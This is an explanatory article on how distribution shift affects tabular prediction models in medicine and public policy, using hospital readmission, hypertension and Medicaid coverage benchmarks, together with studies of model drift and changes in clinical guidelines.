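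"Any return" is also an awkward outcome to predict because it has no fixed period. A patient discharged in early 1999 had almost ten years to come back before the records ended, while one discharged in December 2008 had a few weeks at most. Both versions of the outcome also miss returns to hospitals outside the patient's network, which the database does not cover. A patient who leaves one hospital and is later admitted to a rival outside its network is recorded as never having returned. If the two hospitals later merge their records, the recorded risk for similar patients will rise although nobody's health has changed.

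Strack and colleagues dropped repeat stays because two stays by one person are not independent evidence, but the benchmark keeps nearly all the records. A patient admitted by referral in 2003 and through the emergency room in 2005 can therefore appear in both the training data and the held-out population. Where this happens, the emergency patients were less new to the models than the design suggests.

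### Rankings that last and risks that drift

TableShift compares two groups of patients from the same decade, but a hospital that keeps a model for years needs to know how its performance changes over time. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* tracked seven regression and machine-learning methods over time, using national records of admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The models predicted acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that began in hospital, and death within 30 days of admission, rather than readmission. All seven methods continued to rank patients well but became less well calibrated.

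*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models that Davis and colleagues built on admissions from 2003 and tested on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Over the same period, the patient population grew older, took more medicines, and more often had a history of diabetes or cancer.

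If the falling base rate had been the only change, the damage would have been modest. The base-rate odds fell by about a fifth, so a patient whose risk the old model estimated at 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5%. A hospital that treated patients at a predicted risk of 20% or more would have treated somewhat too many people. But the seven kidney models also diverged from one another when the links between the recorded facts and kidney injury changed (concept shift).

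Random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions. Among the mortality models, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients also drifted less than the other regressions, which suggests that such a penalty may give a simple model some of the stability of a more complex one. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* concludes that every method needs checking and updating, and that regressions need it more often.

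In one study of readmission, logistic regression seemed to stay better calibrated over time than tree-based methods. According to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, Iwagami and colleagues tested several methods on patients from later periods and measured the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Logistic regression stayed close to 1, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93.

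These results conflict less than they seem to. The slope of 0.9 may have been present from the start, because a flexible model fitted its training records too closely, whereas the Veterans Affairs comparison concerns how calibration changed over time. The slope also doesn't reflect the main fault in the kidney models, since a model whose predicted odds of returning are double the true odds for every patient has a perfect slope of 1. Neither study gives a hospital good reason to pick one method and stop checking it.

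Drift can also be far worse than it was for the kidney models. EuroSCORE predicts which patients will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, about a third higher than the actual death rate of 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, almost three times the actual rate, which had fallen to 2.8%.

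The patients looked riskier on paper but died less often, which label shift alone cannot explain. Under strict label shift, fewer deaths would have meant fewer patients who looked high-risk, so the average prediction would have fallen too. Surgeons may have been getting better results with patients who were just as ill, or hospitals may have been recording more risk factors in the same sort of patient. Either way, patients with the same recorded risk factors had become less likely to die.

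### Alerts at two German hospitals

A model can also start interrupting staff more often while its AUC hardly changes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) compares a community hospital in Nürtingen, with 189,775 cases, and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, with 180,976. The researchers trained separate models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury for each hospital. They used records up to 2017 for the community hospital and from 2017 and 2018 for the specialist centre, then tested the models on each later year up to 2021.

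| Hospital and condition | Years compared | Patients with the condition | Patients who set off an alert | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, sepsis | 2018 and 2021 | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% | 0.96, 0.96 |
| Community, delirium | 2018 and 2021 | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% | 0.98, 0.96 |
| Community, kidney injury | 2018 and 2021 | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% | 0.91, 0.91 |
| Specialist, sepsis | 2019 and 2021 | 3.7%, 3.9% | 12.8%, 12.8% | 0.97, 0.98 |
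| Specialist, delirium | 2019 and 2021 | 3.3%, 2.9% | 20.6%, 20.5% | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Specialist, kidney injury | 2019 and 2021 | 25.2%, 25.6% | 32.7%, 32.8% | 0.91, 0.91 |

AUC did not differ significantly between years. Yet sepsis alerts at the community hospital rose by 45% while sepsis stayed equally common, so staff would have received about ten alerts per case of sepsis, up from about seven. The rise began before the pandemic. The researchers link it to longer patient records, which contained more observations that could trigger an alert, but records also grew longer at the specialist hospital, where alerts did not increase.

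The AUCs probably overstate the models' accuracy. Discharge codes do not record when sepsis or delirium began, so the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, and some of the alerts they counted as correct may have come after the illness had started. They also tested the models on stored records rather than running them live on the wards. In the group's earlier work at the same two hospitals, though, similar models run live had an average AUC of 0.942 at discharge, compared with 0.948 on stored records.

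Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the specialist one, but not for kidney injury at either. Kidney injury was by far the most common of the three, so the researchers checked whether its larger numbers explained the difference. They shrank the kidney dataset and then lowered the share of cases in it, and still found no shift. They suspect the difference comes from how they labelled the conditions. They had identified kidney injury by applying fixed criteria to laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from the codes that staff enter at discharge, and coding habits are more likely to change than laboratory measurements.

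They also found no significant change in clinical usefulness, which they measured as net benefit:

net benefit = true alerts per patient − false alerts per patient × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the alert threshold. For sepsis at the community hospital it was about 2.7%, so one true alert offsets the harm of about 36 false ones. If all the extra sepsis alerts in 2021 were false, they did as much harm by this measure as missing about one sepsis case in eleven. The measure counts every false alarm equally, so it doesn't reflect the point at which tired staff start ignoring alarms altogether. Before comparing years, the researchers equalised the share of cases in each, which removed any effect of a changing base rate. They mention that one hospital elsewhere switched off a sepsis model during the pandemic after its alerts had more than doubled.

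### Why the same patient looks different on paper

The diabetes file shows how much record-keeping rules affect the data. Weight is missing from 97% of its rows because, as Strack and colleagues explain, US hospitals did not have to record it in a structured form before a 2009 law. A model trained on this file would learn from weights that staff recorded for only a few unusual patients. A few years later, it might be applied to records that all include weight, even if patients' weights had not changed.

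The German records changed too. The community hospital's data contained no medication records until 2016, and the specialist hospital's contained none until 2018. At the specialist hospital, recorded delirium also became more common while staff were working hard to recognise and treat it. The researchers concluded that the older labels were unreliable and discarded everything before 2017. If they had kept those years, their model would have learned to classify many confused patients as not having delirium when it had only gone undiagnosed.

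A variable's meaning can change even when its name and values stay the same. HbA1c is a blood test that measures average blood sugar over recent months. Doctors ordered it in 18.4% of the hospital stays that Strack and colleagues analysed, and 8.7% of those patients returned within 30 days, compared with 9.4% of the others. Strack and colleagues suspect that ordering the test was a sign that the team was paying attention to the patient's diabetes. If a hospital makes the test routine, even patients whose diabetes gets little attention will have a result, and a model trained on the earlier records will predict a lower risk for all of them.

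A hospital's readmission records include only patients it admitted, so its admission policy affects what a model learns from them. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a heart-failure model built at a specialist hospital with strict admission rules and then used at a community hospital that admits more freely. Suppose the specialist hospital admits people with mild heart failure only if they also have another serious illness. Its records will show mild cases returning often, and the model will predict nearly as high a risk for mild heart failure as for severe. At the community hospital, where most patients with mild heart failure have no other serious illness, the model will overestimate their risk.

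Medicare's penalties changed the outcome that readmission models predict, as well as their inputs. The programme can take up to 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments, and heart failure was one of the first three conditions it covered. Suppose a heart failure patient comes back breathless twelve days after discharge. If the hospital admits him, he counts as a readmission. If it keeps him overnight "under observation", he is officially an outpatient and does not count, though he may get the same kind of bed and the same drugs. The penalties therefore give hospitals a reason to prefer observation, but also a reason to look after patients better once they go home. In the outcome data, a return that a nurse prevented looks the same as one that the hospital classified as observation.

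The penalties also encourage hospitals to record more diagnoses, because Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect for patients that ill, and each extra diagnosis on a claim can raise that number. Around 2011, shortly before the penalties began, Medicare's claims system also started accepting 25 diagnoses per stay instead of about ten. A model that treats a long list of diagnoses as a sign of higher risk would therefore have rated the same patient as riskier, just as hospitals gained a reason to record fewer readmissions. Both changes would push the model towards overestimating risk, much as EuroSCORE did. The diabetes file ends in 2008, so a model trained on it would not reflect these changes.

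## High blood pressure: a new population and a new definition

Blood pressure has no natural boundary between normal and high, so doctors choose the level at which hypertension, the medical name for high blood pressure, begins. A reading of 134/84 gives the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts (134) and between beats (84), in millimetres of mercury. The usual US threshold was 140/90 until November 2017 and has been 130/80 since. A model that predicts hypertension can therefore fail because it is used on different people, or because doctors now classify the same people differently.

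### Training on people of normal weight

The TableShift task on hypertension uses the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey of more than 400,000 US adults a year. Gardner and colleagues predicted whether respondents aged 50 or over had a diagnosis of hypertension from information such as age, sex, race, state, income, employment and other illnesses. They trained models on respondents who were underweight or of normal weight, and held out overweight and obese respondents, who make up 68% of the rows.

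In the training population, 40.2% had a diagnosis, compared with 58.4% of the heavier people. (The benchmark's table of label shifts swaps this task's figure with the one for diabetes.)

| Method | Accuracy, under- and normal-weight | Accuracy, overweight and obese | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 67.8% | 63.4% | −4.4 |
| XGBoost | 67.1% | 58.8% | −8.3 |
| CatBoost | 67.0% | 59.9% | −7.1 |
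| ResNet | 66.7% | 60.8% | −5.9 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 66.4% | 58.3% | −8.1 |
| DRO (a robust training method) | 59.8% | 41.6% | −18.2 |
| Always "no diagnosis" | 59.8% | 41.6% | −18.2 |
| Always "diagnosis" | 40.2% | 58.4% | +18.2 |

Ten of the twelve methods scored within 1.4 points of one another on the training population. On the heavier people, the same ten were spread over 5.1 points. Only LightGBM still clearly beat the better constant answer (giving everyone the same prediction), by 5.0 points. XGBoost beat that answer by 0.4 points, and the simple neural network did not beat it.

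XGBoost was 0.7 points behind LightGBM before the shift and 4.6 points behind after it. The gap also widened both times Gardner and colleagues repeated the tuning and training with different random seeds. In each repeat, LightGBM led by only 0.3 points on the training population, but it led by 5.0 and 4.2 points on the heavier people. Someone comparing in-distribution scores would have picked LightGBM without knowing how much the choice would matter after the shift.

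The two models may have differed in how readily they predicted a diagnosis. Under strict label shift, LightGBM's results would follow if it correctly classified 53% of people with a diagnosis and 77% of those without one. XGBoost's would follow if its figures were 40% and 85%. With these figures, the models would be almost equally accurate when four people in ten have a diagnosis, but XGBoost, which predicts a diagnosis less readily, would do much worse when nearly six in ten do. If label shift fully explained the results, lowering the cutoff for predicting a diagnosis from 50% to about 32% would suit the new population.

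This is probably only part of the explanation. Gardner and colleagues do not list weight among the risk factors used as inputs, and heavier people tend to develop hypertension earlier. Being only 52 is therefore weaker evidence against hypertension in an obese person than in a slim one, and a model trained on slim people would rely too much on age. This difference in how age relates to hypertension is concept shift, which no single cutoff can correct.

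Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to do well on the worst case among populations close to the training data. Here the model's accuracy matches that of always predicting "no diagnosis" in both populations, to a tenth of a percentage point. It was trained on 216,411 rows but apparently learned only that most slim people over 50 have no diagnosis.

### A diagnosis is not a measurement

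Gardner and colleagues say a good model would be useful because hypertension usually has no obvious symptoms, so people can have it for years without knowing. But BRFSS is a telephone survey and doesn't measure blood pressure. Interviewers ask whether a doctor, nurse or other health professional has ever told the respondent that she has high blood pressure. Someone who has it without knowing will answer "no", and the training data will record her as a negative case. The model therefore learns to classify people like her as negative, even though it should identify them.

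The number of such people can be large. *Changes in the prevalence of measures associated with hypertension among Iranian adults* compares self-reported hypertension with measured blood pressure in 9,861 people. Only 18.6% reported hypertension, while 28.9% had high blood pressure by the 140/90 limit. Among those with no history of the condition, 22.7% had readings above that limit. The share in the United States may well differ, since it depends on how often people see a doctor.

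Because of that dependence, a model can appear more or less accurate than it is. Suppose two counties have 1,000 older residents each, and 500 in each county have high blood pressure. In the first county, where most people have a regular doctor, 400 have a diagnosis. In the second, only 250 do. A model trained in the first county predicts a rate of 40% in the second. That is well above the 25% who report a diagnosis in the survey, but closer to the true rate of 50%. A model trained on both counties, with a column for the county, would match the survey answers in each. A health department that used this second model to decide where to send a screening van would choose the first county, where 100 people have undiagnosed high blood pressure, over the second, where 250 do.

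The same problem affects the benchmark's comparison by weight. Heavier people have higher blood pressure on average, but doctors may also check it more often in patients who are obese or have diabetes. Some of the 18-point difference in diagnoses could come from this extra testing, but the survey answers alone are not enough to tell how much.

### The new limit of 2017

Elena, a hypothetical 58-year-old, has a blood pressure of 134/84. In early 2017 her doctor tells her it is a little raised. In 2018 the reading is the same, but the doctor tells her she has hypertension. If an interviewer called her in both years and asked whether a doctor had told her she had hypertension, her answer would change from "no" to "yes" even though her blood pressure had not changed.

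The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the limits that define hypertension from 140 to 130 mmHg for systolic pressure and from 90 to 80 mmHg for diastolic pressure, and a reading at or above either limit is enough (Al Kibria, 2019, *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*). *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* cites an analysis by Muntner and colleagues, who applied the old and new limits to a national sample from 2011 to 2014. The share of US adults with hypertension was 31.9% under the old limits and 45.6% under the new ones.

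A model that predicted the old label perfectly would flag 319 of every 1,000 adults. Under the new definition, 456 have hypertension, so the model would miss 137 of them. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 86.3% and its sensitivity from 100% to 70%, while its specificity would stay at 100%. This is concept shift in the strict sense, so a monitor that checked only the inputs would not detect it.

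Correcting such a model for the new national rate would still leave its predictions for young adults too low, because many of them had readings between the two limits. In the Iranian survey, the new limit raised overall prevalence from 28.9% to 61.0%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.8. Applying that factor to people in their twenties, whose prevalence was 10.6% under the old limit, gives 31%, but the actual figure under the new limit was 38.1%.

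The change is more gradual for a model trained on diagnoses, because someone with a reading of 134/84 is diagnosed only after visiting a doctor who follows the new guideline. *Impact of 2017 ACC/AHA guideline on prevalence, awareness, treatment, control* applied the new definition to 30,424 adults in the Iranian province of Khuzestan. The share of people with hypertension who knew they had it fell from 46% to 23%, because the new definition added many people who had never been told they had it. As these people are diagnosed, the rate of diagnosis can rise even if blood pressure in the population is falling.

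The benchmark's data cover this period. Gardner and colleagues used alternate years of the survey from 2015 to 2021, so "yes" does not mean quite the same thing in every row. This does not explain the gap between slim and heavy people, because both groups include interviews from before and after the change in definition. The survey year is also one of the inputs, so a model can learn that diagnoses became more common, unless it is trained only on the 2015 interviews.

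A change of country can have the same effect as a change of year. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Society of Hypertension in 2023 and the European Society of Cardiology in 2024 both kept the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. Elena therefore has hypertension in Boston but not in Berlin, so a model that had learned the American definition would be wrong about her in Germany.

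### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

The new definition increased the number of adults counted as having hypertension much more than the number recommended medication. According to the same analysis by Muntner and colleagues, the share of US adults recommended medication rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. For people in Elena's range, 130–139 over 80–89, the 2017 guideline recommended drugs only if they had cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, or if their predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years was at least 10%.

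Doctors calculated that risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013. The equations combine age, sex, race, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and blood pressure. Because they take blood pressure as a number, the redefinition of hypertension did not affect them. It would affect a model that takes hypertension as a yes-or-no input, because since 2017 a "yes" has included people with milder disease. The model would still give them the higher risk it had learned from people above 140/90.

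*External validation of pooled cohort equations* notes that the Pooled Cohort Equations came from four US population studies of the 1990s and overestimated risk in several later groups. In one large study, REGARDS, they overestimated risk overall, but not among the people for whom doctors would use them to decide about statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, put the overestimate in contemporary patients at 40% to 80%. This means the equations predicted 140 to 180 heart attacks and strokes for every 100 that occurred.

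With an error of that size, a predicted risk of 10% was really a risk of about 5.6% to 7.1%. At the 10% threshold, doctors were therefore treating 13 to 17 people, rather than nine, who would have had no heart attack or stroke for each one who would.

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT, built on the records of more than 3 million US adults. It starts at age 30 instead of 40, adds kidney function and body mass index, and leaves out race. It can also estimate the risk of any cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, while the older equations covered only heart attacks and strokes. Its estimates are still usually lower. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* compares the two on 50,123 primary-care patients in Tennessee, counting only heart attacks and strokes for both. The average estimated ten-year risk was 7.5% with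 the older equations and 3.6% with PREVENT.

The 2025 US blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT, with heart failure included, and lowered the threshold for people in Elena's range from 10% to 7.5%. Two groups of researchers used national survey data from before the pandemic to estimate how these changes affect who qualifies for drugs. Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*, looked only at people not yet taking them, while Metlock and colleagues included people already on treatment.

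| Adults who qualify for blood pressure drugs | 2017 guideline | 2025 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30–79, treated or not (Metlock and colleagues) | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Aged 20 and over, untreated, drugs at once (Sayed and colleagues) | 18.7% | 18.4% |
| The same people, if lifestyle changes also fail (Sayed and colleagues) | 18.7% | 29.2% |

The changes in the first two rows go in opposite directions, but both are tiny. One reason is that the lower threshold largely offset the lower predictions. Another is that many people qualify regardless of what the equations predict, because their blood pressure is at least 140/90 or they have diabetes or another listed disease.

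Few people's status changed, and the direction of the change varied with sex and age. Metlock and colleagues estimate that about 520,000 adults newly qualify, mostly women, with an average age of 64, and that about 100,000 no longer do, mostly men, with an average age of 55. The women's average risk was 7.3% under the old equations and 8.7% under PREVENT, probably in part because PREVENT counts heart failure. The estimate for the men is based on very few survey respondents.

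The third row of the table reflects a new rule that has little to do with either model's accuracy. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) recommends that people with a blood pressure of at least 130/80 and a PREVENT risk below 7.5% first try three to six months of lifestyle changes. If their pressure is still too high afterward, the guideline recommends drugs for them too. This could add 19 million people to those who qualified for drugs under the 2017 rule, according to Sayed and colleagues. At age 50, the share of untreated adults who qualify would rise from 20.8% to 40.7%.

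### Risk with and without treatment

The main objection to PREVENT is that the old equations may have been more accurate for the patients who matter most, those who have not taken statins. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compares predicted with observed ten-year risk in a large US cohort. Both models ranked people well by risk, but the old equations overestimated risk in the cohort as a whole. Among people who had not taken statins, PREVENT underestimated risk, while the old equations came close to the observed risk in most bands and overestimated it only in the highest tenth.

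Suppose 1,000 people would each have a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke without treatment, and 600 of them take a drug that prevents a third of these events. There will be 40 events among the 600 and 40 among the other 400, so the recorded risk is 8%. A model trained on these records without allowing for the drug will predict 8% for everyone. That is correct on average, but a patient deciding whether to start the drug wants to know her risk without it, which is 10%.

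By this reasoning, some of the old equations' apparent error came from successful treatment, but treatment is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if all 1,000 people in the example took the drug, the old prediction of 10% would be only 50% too high, short of the 80% at the upper end of the range. The comparison by statin use also has a weakness, because people who never start a statin differ from those who do. If doctors prescribe statins to the patients who worry them most, untreated patients may have a lower risk than their records suggest.

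The 2025 blood pressure guideline limits the harm from an underestimate of risk. Suppose Elena's true risk without treatment is 9%, but PREVENT gives 7%. Her doctor will recommend lifestyle changes first, and if her pressure stays at 134/84, she will qualify for drugs a few months later than she should have. Under the 2017 rule, a prediction below the threshold meant no recommendation for drugs.

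With statins, the effect of the new equations depended more on the threshold and other rules for treatment. Among the Tennessee patients who were not taking statins, replacing the old equations with PREVENT reduced the number who qualified by 78%. Spitz and colleagues cite a projection that the same replacement, with the threshold left at 7.5%, would have ended eligibility for 14.3 million US adults. The cholesterol guideline of March 2026 avoided this by lowering the threshold and adding other routes to treatment, including one based on 30-year risk. Spitz and colleagues estimate that the guideline raised the share of adults who qualify from 39.8% to 54.3%.

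Other objections concern particular groups. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* reports that PREVENT gave 97% of the people studied a lower risk than the old equations did, by 6.35 percentage points on average. Its predictions also varied less, with the middle half of patients covering a range of 3.55 points instead of 10.26. The study describes this as a limit on discrimination, but a narrower range does not by itself worsen the ranking of patients by risk. Nor does a difference between two predictions show which is more accurate. The 2026 cholesterol guideline avoids the question for people with HIV aged 40 to 75 by recommending statins for them whatever their cholesterol level.

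Leaving out race is also contested. Supporters argue that racial differences in heart disease come from social conditions rather than biology, so an equation should not treat race as a biological fact. Spitz and colleagues accept this but warn that removing race may lower the estimated risk of some Black adults if the remaining inputs do not fully capture the effects of hardship. PREVENT can use a patient's zip code as a rough measure of deprivation, but only if the clinic enters it. So far, the change has hardly affected how many Black adults qualify for blood pressure drugs. Metlock and colleagues estimate that 8.5 million qualified under the 2017 guideline and 8.6 million under the 2025 one.

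## Public health insurance coverage: when place, group and law change the answer

Whether an American has public health insurance depends partly on rules that differ between states and change from year to year. Most people under 65 with public coverage have Medicaid, which the federal government and the states jointly run for people with low incomes. Carl, a hypothetical 45-year-old in North Carolina, lives alone and earns $12,000 a year. He did not qualify for Medicaid in 2022, but he probably would have if he had lived in Virginia or had a severe disability. He did qualify from December 2023, when North Carolina changed its rules.

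Once Carl applies, the rules determine whether he is eligible, so the agency doesn't need a model to decide. A prediction is more useful for finding people who have not applied. Gardner and colleagues describe this use in TableShift's food stamps task. Many states have cut back their social services, so a cheap screening tool could help outreach workers find people who probably need support. If the tool is wrong, a worker makes an unnecessary visit or someone who needs support gets no letter, but nobody loses coverage because of it.

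Public coverage is an awkward outcome to predict for outreach, because people without it include those with private insurance, uninsured people who don't qualify, and uninsured people who qualify but have not enrolled. Outreach workers want to reach only the last group, and a model trained on this outcome can't separate it from the other two.

### Four million training rows and no disabled people

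The TableShift task uses the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Gardner and colleagues kept people under 65 with a personal income below $30,000, the same filter as in *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). This left 5.9 million records. They trained models on people without disabilities and tested them on people with disabilities, because a disability can make it harder to answer a survey online, by mail, by telephone or in person, and a real dataset might therefore leave these people out.

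In the training population, 22.4% of people had public coverage, compared with 63.6% of disabled people. This is the largest change in base rate among the benchmark's 15 tasks.

| Method | Accuracy, no disability | Accuracy, disability | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 81.4% | 69.0% | −12.4 |
| SAINT (a neural network for tables) | 81.1% | 68.0% | −13.1 |
| XGBoost | 80.5% | 66.1% | −14.4 |
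| LightGBM | 80.3% | 63.9% | −16.4 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 80.8% | 61.2% | −19.6 |
| Label Group DRO (a robust training method) | 77.6% | 36.4% | −41.2 |
| Always "not covered" | 77.6% | 36.4% | −41.2 |
| Always "covered" | 22.4% | 63.6% | +41.2 |

For disabled people, XGBoost was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than predicting that everyone is covered, and CatBoost was 5.4 points more accurate. LightGBM was barely more accurate than that constant prediction, and the simple neural network was less accurate. The margins were also small in the training population, where XGBoost was 2.9 points more accurate than predicting that no one is covered, and CatBoost 3.8 points.

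Label Group DRO is meant to keep a model accurate when the base rate changes. It focuses training on whichever outcome the model currently predicts worse. But on the task where the base rate changes most, it is only as accurate as always predicting "not covered".

The test sets contained half a million cases from one population and more than 800,000 from the other, so chance explains almost none of these differences. A builder who picked the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would have chosen CatBoost, which also did best on disabled people. The test set in the credit task was too small to choose a model this way. Even in the insurance task, the in-distribution ranking was not fully reliable. The simple neural network beat XGBoost by 0.3 points before the shift but trailed it by 4.9 points afterwards.

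The loss of accuracy would mean many wasted calls for an outreach team that contacted everyone the model classified as not covered. Suppose XGBoost correctly classifies 53% of covered people and 88% of the others in both populations, which fits both of its accuracy figures. About 13% of the people without disabilities whom the team contacted would already have public coverage, compared with about 48% of the disabled people it contacted.

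### A separate route to coverage

Disability changes both the base rate and which facts predict coverage, so adjusting the predictions to the new base rate would not fully correct them. That adjustment would be enough if disability multiplied everyone's odds of coverage by the same factor, about six.

Poor people whose disability prevents them from supporting themselves can receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit whose recipients also get Medicaid in most states. People who worked long enough before becoming disabled can receive Social Security Disability Insurance instead, and usually get Medicare after two years. In their summary, Gardner and colleagues describe the people in this task as not eligible for Medicare, but this is true only of those without such a disability. Some of the held-out population probably have public coverage because of their disability.

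The link between income and coverage therefore differs between the two groups. According to the website PolicyRisk, Medicaid covers certain disabled people but not childless working-age adults in most states that have not expanded it. In those states, earning $5,000 instead of $25,000 does not affect eligibility for a childless adult without a disability, but it can determine whether a disabled adult receives Supplemental Security Income and with it Medicaid. The link between employment and coverage differs too. A jobless 50-year-old without a disability may be living on a spouse's earnings, while a jobless 50-year-old with a disability may well be receiving benefits that include insurance.

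Ding and colleagues' version of the task has 19 inputs, including whether the person has difficulty hearing, seeing, or remembering and concentrating. The survey counts anyone with one of these difficulties as disabled, so a training set without disabled people contains no "yes" in those columns. A model trained on it cannot learn how a "yes" relates to coverage, even with another four million rows of the same kind.

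### From one state or year to another

Ding and colleagues built their collection so that researchers could study changes of place and time. It has five prediction tasks, each with 255 datasets, one for every year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. On the coverage task, with models trained and tested on national data from 2018, boosted trees were right 78.5% of the time, logistic regression 75.6%, and always giving the more common answer 70.2%.

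Researchers trained boosted trees on data from one state and tested them on data from all 50. Their main example was predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, but they found the same pattern for public health insurance coverage: a model's accuracy in a new state is unpredictable. It may fall, but it may also rise, because outcomes are easier to predict in some states than in others. Testing a model in one new state and finding no loss of accuracy therefore gives little information about how it will perform in another.

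They also measured demographic parity, which here means that the model gives a positive prediction to equal shares of white and Black people. When they adjusted a model to achieve parity in one state, it often did not achieve it in another. An outreach programme that had balanced its list in one state would have to check the balance again in the next.

Place affects accuracy even when a model is used where it was trained. For the income task, one national model was 81.7% accurate, while separate models for each state were 82.8% accurate overall, partly because that task's inputs do not include the state. The coverage task's inputs do include it, so a national model can learn, as a single-state model cannot, that people like Carl have Medicaid in some states and not in others.

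Models carried over better to later years than to other states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly on the income task, and it also declined on most of the other four tasks, which include public coverage. Demographic parity hardly changed. They leave open why models carry over better between years than between states. For public coverage, one likely reason is that most states kept the same broad eligibility rules through most of those years, while the rules differed widely between states. If so, the result doesn't show how well a model would perform in a year when the rules change.

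### Knowing only who lives in the new state

Alvarez, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees*, imagine a public administrator who wants to find people not receiving benefits they are entitled to. She has coverage records only from another state, but she knows the make-up of her own state's population, such as how many people there are of each age, sex and race. They developed a way to use these population figures when training a decision tree.

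To pick each question in a decision tree, the training program calculates how much each candidate would reduce uncertainty about the outcome:

information gain = H(group) − share "yes" × H("yes" group) − share "no" × H("no" group)

H, the entropy of the outcome, is zero when everyone in a group has the same outcome and highest when the group is evenly split. A standard tree takes the shares from the training state, while the adapted tree takes them from the administrator's own state. The adapted tree therefore gives a question about citizenship more weight if many non-citizens live in the administrator's state.

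The adapted tree also re-estimates how common coverage is in each group. Suppose that, among unmarried people in the training state, 40% of those under 30 and 20% of those over 30 have coverage, and the two age groups are the same size. Then 30% of unmarried people there have coverage. In the administrator's state, 80% of unmarried people are under 30, so the estimate becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. This is correct only if unmarried people in each age group have the same chance of coverage in both states. This assumption is called covariate shift.

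Alvarez and colleagues tested the method on the 2017 coverage data with every combination of training and test state, 2,500 pairs in total. They used each person's education, marital status, age, sex, citizenship and race. A standard tree trained in another state was usually less accurate than one trained in the test state. On average, the adapted tree recovered 16.6% of this loss, so a loss of six points would shrink to about five. The adapted tree was more accurate than the standard tree in 48% of the pairs, equally accurate in 26% and less accurate in the rest.

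The result was modest because the covariate shift assumption mostly failed. Apart from citizenship and race, the six facts were distributed similarly across states, but the link between each fact and coverage differed much more. One would expect this if state law decides who qualifies, and Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of difference in other comparisons of census data. In pairs of states where the link was most similar, the adapted tree recovered 25.3% of the loss. It still recovered 17.5% when it had only two-way tables, such as age by sex, which statistical agencies commonly publish.

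The administrator could not easily tell whether her state was one of the favourable cases, because she would need coverage records from her own state to measure how similar the links are. The test also slightly favoured the method, which re-estimates coverage using one chosen fact, such as age in the example above. Alvarez and colleagues used outcomes from the test state to help choose that fact, but in practice an expert would have to choose it.

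### Medicaid expansion and the pandemic

Ding and colleagues' data end in 2018, and Alvarez and colleagues used a single earlier year, so neither study measures how a model would have performed after later changes in the law. The effects of those changes are inferred from the rules.

Since 2014, the federal government has paid most of the cost for states that extend Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act to nearly all adults with household incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. *5 Key Facts About Medicaid Expansion* (2025), from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 41 states that have done so, including the District of Columbia, 27 of them in 2014 and 14 later. In 2023, 15.5% of adults under 65 were uninsured in states that had not expanded Medicaid, compared with 8.9% in states that had, although the two groups of states also differ in other ways.

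North Carolina's Medicaid expansion took effect on 1 December 2023. Carl's recorded facts could have been identical in 2022 and 2024, but he qualified only in 2024, which is an example of concept shift. Poor children and people on Supplemental Security Income already qualified, so their chance of coverage changed much less. If an agency raised every prediction to match the state's new overall rate, it would overestimate coverage for these groups and still underestimate it for Carl.

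Medicaid eligibility depends on household income, but the 19 inputs include only the person's own income. This omission matters more after the expansion. Suppose a married woman in Carl's town earns $12,000 and her husband earns $150,000. Neither she nor Carl qualified before the expansion, and only Carl qualified afterwards. A model trained on the old records would have had little basis for distinguishing between them.

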